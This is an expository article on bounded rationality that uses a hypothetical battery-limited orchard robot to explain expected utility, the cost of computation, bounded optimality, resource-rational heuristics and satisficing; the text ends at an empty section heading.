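# Bounded rationality and goal-setting in resource-limited reasoners

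## What limits a reasoner, and what counts as a goal

Bounded rationality is rational choice judged in light of a reasoner's limits and environment. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the idea to study people, animals, firms and machines that must decide without the time, knowledge or computing power to work everything out. Most of this work concerns how these reasoners should pursue the goals they already have. A smaller, more contentious part concerns where the goals come from, and whether a reasoner whose instincts leave open what to pursue could settle the question by thinking.

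A hypothetical robot in an orchard has a battery that lasts forty minutes and a dock where it can recharge. Its memory holds notes on thirty places, after which each new note overwrites an old one. At each step it can roll in one of eight directions, pick up whatever is in front of it, or stay put. It could use these actions to gather the fallen apples it can see, look for more apples beyond the hedge, return to the dock, or map the rows. If its builders left no rule for which of these comes first, the robot has to decide what to pursue as well as how to pursue it, with very little battery and memory for either decision.

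The field grew from the work of Herbert Simon, an American social scientist. Miłkowski (2016) points out in *Models of Environment* that Simon acknowledged in a 1956 paper that his account of choice resembled the robots Grey Walter had built.

### Expected utility

The usual standard of perfect rationality is to maximise expected utility. The reasoner lists everything it could do and, for each option, everything that might come of it. It puts a number on how good each outcome would be (the outcome's utility) and multiplies that number by the probability that the option leads there. Then it adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the largest sum. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

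EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · u(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the reasoner does *a*, and u(*s*) is the utility of *s*.

Suppose the robot can pick up four apples nearby for certain, or search beyond the hedge, where it has a 30% chance of finding twenty apples, a 60% chance of finding none and a 10% chance of getting stuck with a flat battery. If an apple counts as 1 and a flat battery as −30, the nearby apples are worth 4 and the trip is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the robot should stay. If a flat battery counted as only −10, the trip would be worth 5 and the robot should go. Getting these probabilities and values is harder than doing the calculation.

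According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula if they satisfy three conditions, a result that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. First, the agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not go round in circles. Second, if it ranks gamble P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good as Q, so nothing can be infinitely better than anything else. Third, mixing the same gamble into both options must not reverse the agent's ranking of them.

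In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what the classical picture requires of an organism. It must specify every possible outcome exactly, with no room for unanticipated consequences, assign each a definite pay-off, put all the pay-offs in one consistent order, and know either the outcomes or their probabilities. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform, or could perform, such computations in choices of any complexity.

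The number of plans available to the robot supports his claim. With ten possible actions at each step, it has 100 two-step plans, 1,000 three-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to evaluate all the twenty-step plans. This count assumes that every action works as intended. If each action can turn out in two ways, such as a clean roll or a skid, there are 20²⁰ possible histories, or about 10²⁶.

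A planner doesn't have to enumerate plans like this. Many plans lead to the same situation, so it can work out the best continuation from each situation once and store it, which programmers call dynamic programming. This works well when there are few situations. But to plan a whole day's foraging, the planner has to keep track of where the robot is (say 100 squares), how much charge it has (say 40 levels) and which of, say, thirty apples are still on the ground. That comes to 100 × 40 × 2³⁰, or more than four trillion situations, and the robot can keep only thirty notes. Clever methods can handle larger problems that have the right structure, but no known method removes the limit for decision problems in general.

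Simon made a similar count for chess. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried. A player who searches this way finds a good move but has no assurance that it is the best one. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it.

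In that paper, Simon still wrote of "limited" rationality. He coined the term "bounded rationality" in *Models of Man* (1957) to criticize the economists' picture of a perfectly informed and perfectly calculating "economic man". The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2015) notes in *Simon and the Sirens* that the idea was already in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the revised version of Simon's doctoral dissertation at Chicago. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008), an entry for a dictionary of economics, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the limits of the decision-maker's knowledge and computational capacity.

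### The kinds of limit

The phrase "limits of knowledge and computational capacity" covers several limits that affect decisions in different ways. Any reasoner with a body has all of them to some degree, which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak called the "finitary predicament". Psychologists have measured some of them in people, and the measurements below come from the survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

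Time is the simplest limit. The world can change while a reasoner calculates. Daylight fades, a deer eats the apples, or a robot's battery drains. Running out of time ends deliberation, often at a moment the reasoner did not choose, so a method that has a passable answer ready early can beat one that delivers a perfect answer late.

Limited computation constrains a reasoner even when no deadline is near. In an example the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1967, a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The bettor needs no more facts about the world, only the calculation. Expected-utility theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so to comply with the theory the bettor would have to work out the digit, which is wasteful if the computing costs more than the prize.

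Checking one's own beliefs for consistency runs into the same trouble. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations of true and false to go through. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that this would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia mistakenly calls these combinations "pairs of beliefs". There are only 9,730 pairs, and checking them would not be enough, because every pair can be consistent while the whole set is not.) Here too, the estimate is for the crudest method. Modern programs settle many such checks quickly, though no known program is quick on all of them.

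Memory limits how much a reasoner can consider at once and affects what it recalls later. George Miller estimated in 1956 that human short-term memory holds seven items, plus or minus two; later work suggests that it may hold as few as four. People can hold more by "chunking", so that eight separate words become four phrases such as "yellow dog" and "red apples". A person comparing twelve flats cannot keep them all in mind, and ends up comparing the current one with a vague memory of the rest. Practice at recalling some things can also make others harder to recall. Macrae and MacLeod (1999) gave people twenty facts about a fictional island and had half of the people practise ten of the facts. That group remembered those ten better, and the other ten worse, than the people who had not practised.

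Attention determines what enters a decision. People can track about four or five moving objects at once, and a demanding task leaves little capacity for anything else. Simon's model allows for this by distinguishing the set of alternatives open to an organism from the smaller set that it "considers". A reasoner cannot choose an option it never considers, however good that option is. The gap in the hedge may be in plain view of the robot's camera, but the robot will not consider it if its processor is busy with the apple in front.

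Information is a different kind of limit, because a reasoner can't get more of it by thinking harder. If the robot has never been beyond the hedge, it can't compute whether there are apples there. It has to go and look, or guess. In Simon's terms, the reasoner starts with a rough idea of which actions lead to which outcomes and can refine it by using more resources, so it must also decide how far to refine it.

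The limits also trade off against each other. Notes on yesterday's good spots reduce the computing needed today, if there is memory to store them, while a trip to gather information uses time and charge. Simon argued that internal constraints belong among the givens of a decision problem just as the terrain does, so part of a creature's environment can be inside its own body. Top speed and computing capacity are both such constraints, so it is odd for a theory of rational choice to count a hedge as an obstacle but leave out the processor.

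### Goals, means and utility functions

In the calculations above, someone had already assigned a value of 1 to each apple and −30 to a flat battery. Without those values, it is less clear what the robot's goal is, or what it means for the robot to have one.

A goal is a state of affairs that a system represents and steers towards by choosing actions it believes will bring that state about. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use this definition to distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. A classic test of whether a rat in a maze is acting on a goal or a habit is to move the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot was after the water, while one that keeps going there was probably acting on habit. Abel and Ho add that goals combine, and that they have to be combined before planning. Someone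 who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will build up slowly. Combining the best plan for each goal does not in general give the best plan for both, so a limited reasoner has to do some new thinking for every new combination.

A final goal, or final end, is something a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A means is anything the system does or uses to reach a goal, so a subgoal is a means that has itself become a target, with means of its own. If the robot's final goal is to collect apples, reaching the dock is a subgoal. A second robot might have staying charged as its final goal. Someone who watched both robots for an afternoon might not be able to tell them apart, since both drive to the dock whenever they run low. But once the last apple is collected, the first robot has no more reason to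 recharge, while the second still does.

A fallback is not a subgoal, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who would most like to spend Saturday visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. John turns out to be away. Under the paper's definitions, her goal is still to visit John, because a goal is the outcome she most prefers among those she finds acceptable. Her intention is now to visit her parents, because an intention has to fit her beliefs about what is possible. Visiting her parents is a fallback because it replaces the visit to John and does nothing to bring it about. The paper's "intention" is closer to Abel and Ho's "goal", which is what actually steers behaviour, so readers who move between the two literatures have to watch for the change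 in terms.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and, where there is risk, preferred gambles have higher expected utility. The numbers represent only these preferences, so they still describe the same agent if all are doubled and increased by seven.

A system can have a goal without having a utility function. If the robot's only task is to be on the dock by dusk, its planner can treat this as a yes-or-no condition. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that could end on the dock, and the robot carries out the first one found. If a fallen branch blocks the way, the planner searches again. This behaviour is goal-directed, but nothing in the robot ranks arriving with twelve apples above arriving with three, or a plan that works nine times in ten above one that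 works six times in ten. An observer could define a utility function that assigns 1 to being on the dock and 0 to everything else, but the robot would not be maximising its expected value. That would require picking the nine-in-ten plan, and the robot takes whichever plan turns up first.

In other cases no utility function could fit even in principle. Suppose the robot wants both apples and a good map, but has no rate of exchange between them. It has no preference between ten apples with two mapped rows and four apples with six mapped rows. Adding an eleventh apple improves the first package, but the robot still has no preference between it and the second. If the original packages had been equally good, the extra apple would have made the first one better, so no assignment of single numbers can represent these preferences. Simon thought that people are often in the same position, as when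 they compare two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. Such preferences break the condition that an agent can rank any two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this condition is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. That seems right, at least for an agent that has never had to work out the exchange rate.

Engineers who build learning machines often write a goal as a reward, a number that the machine receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Some goals cannot be expressed this way. Abel and Ho report a theorem from earlier work by Abel and colleagues: for any finite environment of the kind that reinforcement learning assumes, there is some way of sorting courses of behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward can express if it depends only on the latest state. For example, suppose a robot must pass two trees,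 going left or right of each, and the goal is to pass both on the same side. Call the rewards for left and right *l*₁ and *r*₁ at the first tree and *l*₂ and *r*₂ at the second. Both *l*₁ + *l*₂ and *r*₁ + *r*₂ must then exceed both *l*₁ + *r*₂ and *r*₁ + *l*₂. But the two good totals add up to the same amount as the two bad ones, so they cannot both be larger than both bad ones. One bit of memory, recording which side the robot took at the first tree, would solve the problem, because the reward could then depend on it.

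### Choosing means and choosing ends

Three questions follow. How should a limited reasoner choose means to its goals? Can it also use reasoning to choose its goals, including its final goals? Which creatures and machines actually do either?

The founders of the field worked almost entirely on the means of achieving goals. Simon defined substantive rationality as behaviour appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions. His own alternative, which focused on how people reach decisions, changed the account of reasoning more than the role of goals. Daston says that bounded rationality, even in its widest use, concerns efficient means to a given end. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes a passage from the 1980s in which Simon went further, saying that reasoning can begin only once it has values and facts as inputs, and that any attempt to justify those inputs by logic leads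 back to further values and facts that somebody has postulated.

His 1955 paper allows a small exception to this. He wrote that the consequences an organism experiences may change its pay-off function, because it does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Tasting the cheese could be a way of learning about an end, or it could only supply another fact about how to serve an end that was fixed all along, namely eating what one likes. Much of the disagreement over whether reasoning can arrive at final goals is about which of these descriptions is right.

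## What it is rational to do when thinking has a cost

The orchard robot has a passable plan, but it could run one more simulation before it sets off. The simulation would use charge worth 0.3 apples and has a 20% chance of finding a plan that is better by 2 apples. The average gain would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 apples, which is more than the 0.3 used, so the robot should run the simulation. If the chance were only 10%, the average gain would be 0.2 apples, and the robot should set off with the plan it has. The robot would break even if the chance were 15%.

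### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from more thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. The philosopher Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes it as

value of computation = (U(π) − U(δ)) − C(π),

where δ is what the agent would do without further thought, π is the deliberation it could go through first, U is how well each turns out on average, and C is the cost of deliberating. The cost is what the same time, memory or energy could have achieved elsewhere. A computation that cannot change the decision only has a cost, so a simulation that would leave the robot's plan as it was, whatever the result, is worth −0.3.

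Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, include the cost of computing in an agent's pay-offs. In one example, an agent must say whether a number is prime. A right answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and running a program for more than about a million steps subtracts 10. Suppose the agent trusts its program to be right and thinks the program has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. The expected pay-off from running it is 10 − 10/3, or about 6.7, so the agent should run it. If the chance were 5%, the expected pay-off would be only 0.5, and the agent should pass.

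Expected-utility theory assumes that the agent already knows whether a number is prime, just as it assumes that the agent knows the digit of π in Savage's example. Halpern and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting the agent assign some probability to "impossible" states, in which a number that is not prime counts as prime.

Their approach also puts a value on information that the usual theory counts as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and the combination is 40 binary digits long. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, so the standard calculation gives those digits a value of zero. But at one combination a second, trying every combination would take about 35,000 years without those digits and 12 days with them.

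Thinking often comes in steps, and the reasoner has to decide when to stop. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that guesses a hidden bit, earns 1 if it is right, and pays for each signal it reads. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time and costs 0.03, and the agent decides in advance how many to read. If it guesses the bit that most of its signals indicate, it will be right 70% of the time with one signal, 78.4% with three and 83.7% with five. Subtracting the cost of the signals leaves an expected payoff of 0.670, 0.694 and 0.687, so the agent should read three. Halpern and colleagues use this kind of model to explain why people give early evidence too much weight.

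A second signal, however, has no value on its own. If it agrees with the first, the agent's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the agent can do no better than chance, so its overall accuracy remains 70%. A reasoner that looked only one signal ahead would therefore stop after the first and miss the gain from reading two more. Estimating the value of computation correctly requires looking further ahead, which itself takes computation.

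### The regress of deliberation

The robot has the same difficulty, because it needs an estimate to find out whether the chance of a better plan is 20% or 10%, and making one uses charge. If the estimate uses charge worth 0.15 apples, the robot ends up 0.05 apples worse off on average even when the estimate correctly leads it to run the simulation. Perhaps it should not have made the estimate, but it would also have to think about whether to make one.

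*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the regress formally. If maximising U(π) takes too many resources, a reasoner can subtract the search costs C(π) and try to maximise U′(π) = U(π) − C(π) instead. But this is the same kind of problem, with its own search costs C′, so the reasoner should maximise U′ − C′, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before. A robot with ten plans to compare could examine them in 3,628,800 different orders, and it would also have to decide when to stop.

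According to Icard, many people have concluded, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did in 1949, that a theory of limited reasoners should give up on optimisation. In practice, a reasoner can stop the regress of thinking about how to think at any level by following a fixed rule. Chess programs do this when they cap the number of moves they look ahead, and applying the cap takes almost no computation. The designer still has to choose which fixed rule to give the machine.

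### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give the designer the job of choosing a program. The machine then runs it without having to work out whether another program would have been better.

The two computer scientists were reacting to three older standards. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which no program can deliver in a non-trivial environment, because computing takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the program eventually return the action that would have been best when it started, so a chess program could meet this standard while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, which leads to the regress. Russell and Subramanian proposed to optimise over programs instead, since a program is what a designer actually controls.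 Their definition of the bounded-optimal program is

*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all *l* in L_M.

The terms are as follows:

- *M* is the architecture, meaning the machine that runs the program one time step at a time. In each step it takes in a percept, carries out a finite number of instructions, updates its internal state and puts out an action. If the program has not reached a decision yet, the action may be to do nothing.
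- L_M is the finite set of programs that *M* can run, and *l* is one of them.
- **E** is the set of environments that the machine might face, with a probability for each.
- V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average score of program *l* on machine *M*. A utility function scores the whole history that the program brings about in each environment, and the average weights each score by the probability of that environment.
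- "argmax" picks out the program with the highest average score. If there is a tie, any of the winners will do.

The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so the utility function has no separate term for the cost of thinking. A chess program that thinks too long loses on time, and that loss is part of the history that the utility function scores.

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best expected score at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which one.

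They could find the best program for simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. The machine does none of the arithmetic used to choose the program. In one numerical example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 (the expected reward for following each one's recommendation) and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs only the most accurate procedure, it finishes in time 30% of the time and scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The middle procedure finishes in time half the time and scores 0.25. Running all three, fastest first, also scores 0.25, because the machine has a rough answer ready if the deadline comes early. If the deadline always fell at exactly 8 seconds, the most accurate procedure would be best.

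One objection to bounded optimality is that designers are limited reasoners too. Icard cites arguments that finding the best strategy under given limits is often as hard as the original task, and that this difficulty would keep evolution from finding it as well. He replies that the standard assesses an agent from outside and does not require the agent to try to meet it. This seems to be the right way to understand bounded optimality. By this standard, an agent sometimes does best not to deliberate at all. The standard explains what would make one program better than another, though it does not give the designer a method for finding the best one. A designer can often compare two programs by running both.

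### Resource rationality

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, replace the machine with a brain and its programs with the minds that the brain could implement. The resource-rational mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime. Because nobody can work that out, they divide life into episodes and define the best heuristic (a simple procedure for reaching a judgement or decision) for one episode:

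*h** = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(*t*_h, ρ, λ)] }.

The maximum is over the heuristics that the brain can execute, and E is an expected value. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs (*t*_h), the mental resources it uses (ρ) and the value of using one unit of those resources elsewhere for one unit of time (λ). Other researchers call nearly the same approach "computational rationality".

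Lieder and Griffiths do not suppose that people solve this equation whenever they make a decision. They propose that most of the optimization has already happened through evolution, childhood development and learning, so a person can usually rely on a rule that is good enough for the situation. Evolution and learning are also limited by the information available, so the rules will not be perfect.

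Anchoring is one of the best-known applications. When people see a roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, their estimates lean towards the number on the wheel. Icard describes a model by Lieder and colleagues in which people start from the anchor and make a series of random adjustments, favouring more plausible values. Each adjustment takes time, so at some point the next one is not worth making.

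A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why an error remains. Suppose a person starts 20 points away from the answer, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and each adjustment and each point of final error carry a penalty of 1. The person should stop after seven adjustments, leaving an error of about 4 points on the anchor's side. If the penalty for error doubles, the person should make ten adjustments, leaving an error of about 2 points. The full model likewise predicts less bias when errors carry a larger penalty, and in people who know more about the subject.

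Ortega and colleagues point out that, for any behaviour, someone can construct an objective that the behaviour maximises. A resource-rational explanation therefore has little value unless there are independent reasons to accept the goals and costs it assumes. Researchers often estimate the exchange rate between thinking and results from the data, but Icard notes that they must apply the same rate to every strategy they compare, so they cannot invent a new cost for each awkward result.

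A 2013 reading study by Lewis and colleagues, which Icard describes, meets this requirement fairly well. Participants saw six four-letter strings, such as "aunt" and "leil", and had to say whether all of them were words. The researchers already knew a good deal about the delays in sending signals to the eyes and planning eye movements. They still had to determine how much evidence a reader needs before moving to the next string and how much before answering. They calculated the best values for three pay-off schemes that rewarded speed and accuracy in different proportions, and these closely matched what people did under all three. Models without the physical limits fitted the data worse, whereas a better fit would have counted against the explanation.

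Other results are less favourable. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Holmes and Cohen (2014) on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. People gathered more evidence than would maximise their reward per second. They may not be resource-rational in such tasks, or the model may leave out a factor such as a dislike of being wrong. Researchers could test the second explanation by measuring that dislike separately and using it to predict behaviour in a new task, but adding it to the model only to remove the misfit would not test it.

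Lieder and Griffiths's procedure allows a researcher to stop revising a model even when people's behaviour still differs substantially from its predictions, if the model represents the known constraints reasonably well. That is sensible advice for modelling, but it means that a misfit need not count against resource rationality in general. Although individual models can be refuted, the broad claim that human thinking makes near-optimal use of its resources is much harder to test. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how far that claim is true.

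### Information-theoretic bounded rationality

All these approaches need some measure of the cost of thinking. Ortega and colleagues measure it by how far deliberation moves an agent from its default choice. Before deliberating, the agent would choose option *x* with probability Q(*x*). Afterwards it chooses *x* with probability P(*x*). The best P is the one that maximises

Σ P(*x*) U(*x*) − (1/α) Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

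The first sum is the expected utility. The second is zero if the agent sticks to its default and grows as P moves away from Q. The number α sets the exchange rate between the two, and a higher α means that departing from the default is cheaper. The solution is

P(*x*) = Q(*x*) e^(αU(*x*)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0. The table shows the probability of choosing the better one for an agent with no initial leaning and for one whose habits favour the worse option nine times in ten. The last column shows the first agent's expected utility minus the information cost.

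| α | Better option, even default | Better option, default of 10% | Net value, even default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

At α = 2, the agent with the bad habit still picks the worse option more than half the time. Icard reports that Lai and Gershman (2021) used a related cost, with a person's average behaviour as the default, to explain why people repeat familiar actions when other actions would be better.

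An agent can produce exactly these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(*x*) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the two-option case with α = 2, it accepts the better option every time it draws it and the worse one about 14% of the time. This is a kind of satisficing. The expected number of draws depends on how common good options are under the default, not on the total number of options, so the method works even with a million of them.

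Ortega and colleagues also have an answer to the regress. Their agent never calculates the cost of its own thinking. It tries to maximise U until it runs out of resources, at a moment it cannot foresee, and then acts on the best answer it has. To an observer, the agent appears to maximise utility minus a cost.

The theory's main weakness is that it represents all of an agent's limits with a single number, α. An agent with plenty of time and little memory could have the same α as one with little time and plenty of memory. The information cost also doesn't measure how hard a choice is to work out. If an agent initially treats all ten digits as equally likely, becoming certain of a digit of π has the same information cost (about 2.3/α) whether it is the third digit or the billionth. The search procedure assumes that checking any one option takes a fixed amount of work, which suits finding a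 long straw in a huge pile but not arithmetic.

### The case for simple heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have a more basic objection to optimising. To optimise, a reasoner needs the right probabilities, and outside casinos and laboratories it rarely has them. They argue that a simple rule that ignores most of the information can then be more accurate than an elaborate method, and take less effort. They call this the "less is more" effect. With one of their rules, take-the-best, a reasoner compares two options on the most reliable clue. If that clue favours one option, the reasoner picks it, and otherwise moves on to the next clue.

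Icard, citing Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), writes that people perform decidedly worse when they try to use a supposedly optimal method than when they use simple heuristics.

The orchard robot illustrates how ignoring information might help. Suppose it has to predict how many apples each tree will drop on a typical day. The trees' true averages vary around the orchard's average with a standard deviation of 1 apple, and each tree's daily counts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 3. The robot has three notes on each tree. If it averages each tree's notes separately, its mean squared error is 3²/3 = 3. If it ignores the differences between trees and predicts the orchard's average for all of them (assuming it knows that figure well), its error is only 1. Separate averages are more accurate than the orchard's average only when there are more than nine notes per tree, and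 a memory of thirty notes can hold that many for only three trees.

Icard replies that the "less is more" claim fits his framework. If a heuristic beats a Bayesian method in some environment, then the heuristic is simply a program with a higher value there, and the Bayesian method was optimal only for a different environment. Lieder and Griffiths likewise expect their analysis to favour simple heuristics nearly every time, because it penalises more elaborate methods for the mental work they require. In the orchard, the best prediction gives a weight of one quarter to a tree's own notes and three quarters to the orchard's average, which reduces the error to 0.75.

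But to find those weights, the robot has to know the two standard deviations. If it believed that the trees' averages had a standard deviation of 5 when the true value was 1, it would give a tree's own notes a weight of 0.89, and its error would be 2.4, far larger than the simple rule's. Lieder and Griffiths allow for ignorance by averaging over the environments that fit the information so far, but this requires a probability for each environment, and Gigerenzer argues that a reasoner may have no good basis for those probabilities. The reply shows that a simple heuristic can be the best program for a limited reasoner, but not that optimisation is a good way to find one. Trying out several rules may work better.

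### Where the utilities come from

Both sides of this dispute take goals as given and assess a way of thinking by how well it serves them. For Russell and Subramanian, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. Ortega and colleagues treat it as an input to a decision problem, and Lieder and Griffiths begin an analysis by specifying the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. Icard lists several possible sources of utilities, including an experimenter's instructions, reproductive fitness, pleasure, the agent's own preferences and what is objectively good, but does not choose between them. His conclusions about the best an agent can do are conditional on its limits and on an assumption about what it means for things to go well for it.

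These standards can still help a reasoner choose subgoals. If the robot's final goal is to collect apples, it can treat "map the rows first" as one more plan and compare the apples it would gain with the charge it would use. Choosing a final goal is different, because bounded optimality gives no reason to prefer one utility function to another. Builders who valued apples would want a different program for the same robot than builders who valued maps. If the builders supplied no utilities, the robot could not even decide whether to run the simulation, because "better by 2" would have no meaning.

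## Satisficing and deciding how much to aim for

The orchard robot's builders might tell it that twelve apples make a good day, without saying what a thirteenth would be worth. Twelve is an aspiration level, the threshold an option must reach to count as good enough. It replaces a whole table of values, but somebody or something still has to set it.

### Simon's model of search

In his 1955 paper, Simon reduced the pay-off function to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The reasoner first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes. Then it looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all in that set, gathering information only about the actions that might qualify. It examines the alternatives one at a time and takes the first that passes. This test is cautious, so the robot would reject a trip beyond the hedge that usually brings back twenty apples if it knew that the trip sometimes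 brings back none.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that a two-valued pay-off ignores the seller's preference for $25,000 over $16,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to answer the $16,000 offer before knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000.

The aspiration level rises when the reasoner easily finds satisfactory alternatives and falls when it has trouble finding any, so that in the long run some alternatives pass, but not too many. A reasoner can also respond to failure by considering alternatives it had ignored. Simon called an organism more persistent if it responds more by widening its search and less by lowering its level. A robot that finds no plan for twelve apples could settle for ten, or it could start considering the gap in the hedge.

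Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found much the same pattern among 628 used-car dealers, 97% of whom used some form of satisficing. Most began with a price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut it by about 3% if the car had not sold after 24 days. A minority of 19%, mostly smaller dealers, set a low price and kept it.

An aspiration level can also affect where a reasoner looks next. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) analyses a model in which the level serves as the starting estimate for every action, so the agent assumes that an untried action will just meet it. As a result, the agent explores while its results fall short of the level and settles once they reach it. For example, if the level is 0.6 and has the weight of one earlier trial, an agent that has tried one action nine times with an average result of 0.5 estimates that action's value as (0.6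 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.51. This is below the 0.6 it expects from an untried action, so it switches. If the average had been 0.7, the estimate would be 0.69 and the agent would stay with the action it had tried.

A sharp threshold has the drawback of counting a narrow miss the same as a large one. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) replaces it with a soft threshold that has some tolerance on either side.

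### Satisficing and the cost of search

Many economists think satisficing is just a form of optimisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists still commonly treat a limited reasoner as a utility maximiser with extra constraints. On this view, a seller who stops at a good-enough offer is maximising utility after counting the cost of waiting for a better one.

The simplest search problem shows how strong this objection is. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each search costs *c*, and the searcher can go on for as long as it likes. If it has an offer of *x*, one more search has a probability of 1 − *x* of finding something better, and the improvement then averages (1 − *x*)/2. At the best threshold, the expected gain from another search equals its cost:

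(1 − *x*)²/2 = *c*, so *x* = 1 − √(2*c*).

This holds for costs up to 0.5, above which a search costs more than the average offer is worth. If *c* = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five reaches it, so the searcher makes five searches on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted offer averages 0.9, for a net result of 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would leave 0.71, and a threshold of 0.95 would leave 0.575 because it would take twenty searches on average.

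In this case the objection is right. The aspiration level is the solution to an optimisation problem, and "good enough" means only that another search isn't worth its cost. A level that falls over time doesn't refute the objection either. Simon's appendix gives the optimal acceptance prices for a seller who must sell by a fixed date. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect from the remaining days. With five offers to come, no search costs, and offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before, the best thresholds are about 0.74, 0.70, 0.63, 0.50 and 0. An observer therefore can't tell from falling prices alone whether a seller is optimising or satisficing.

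To use these formulas, the searcher must know the range of possible offers and how likely each one is. It must also know that the next offer doesn't depend on the last, that the market won't change while it waits, what a search costs in the same units as the offers, and whether there is a deadline. Simon noted that his seller would need "virtually complete information" about the offers in all the relevant later periods. He also wrote that "the behaving organism does not in general know" the costs of searching.

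Misjudging the range of offers can do more harm than misjudging the cost of a search. If the searcher thinks a search costs 0.005 when it really costs 0.02, it will set a threshold of 0.9 and average 0.75 after search costs, instead of 0.8. But if it thinks offers range up to 1 when they stop at 0.7, it will keep paying to search for an offer of 0.8 that never comes.

A searcher that starts at 0.8 and lowers its level by 0.05 after each refusal avoids this. The table compares the average net results, with 0.02 subtracted for each search.

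| Rule | Offers from 0 to 1 | Offers from 0 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.8 | 0.80 | Never stops |
| Start at 0.8, drop 0.05 after each refusal | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Best threshold for the true range | 0.80 | 0.53 |

With the falling level, a searcher gives up 0.03 when their beliefs about the offers are right. When those beliefs are wrong, the searcher still gets more than four fifths of what a fully informed searcher would get.

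An optimiser could also lower its threshold after a run of poor offers if it had started with a probability for each possible range. But Gigerenzer's objection applies here too, since the searcher may have no good basis for those probabilities, and it would have to redo a much harder calculation after each offer. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described a choice between the best solution for a simplified world and a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and did not claim that either is always better.

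Satisficing in this situation requires only a level, a comparison, a rule for stopping and a rule for changing the level. A designer who knew how often each range of offers occurs could work out the best starting level and step. Without that knowledge, the searcher can still follow the procedure, but it has no guarantee of a good result. The 0.05 in the example was arbitrary, and if offers never exceeded 0.1, the searcher would need at least sixteen searches.

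### An organism with several needs

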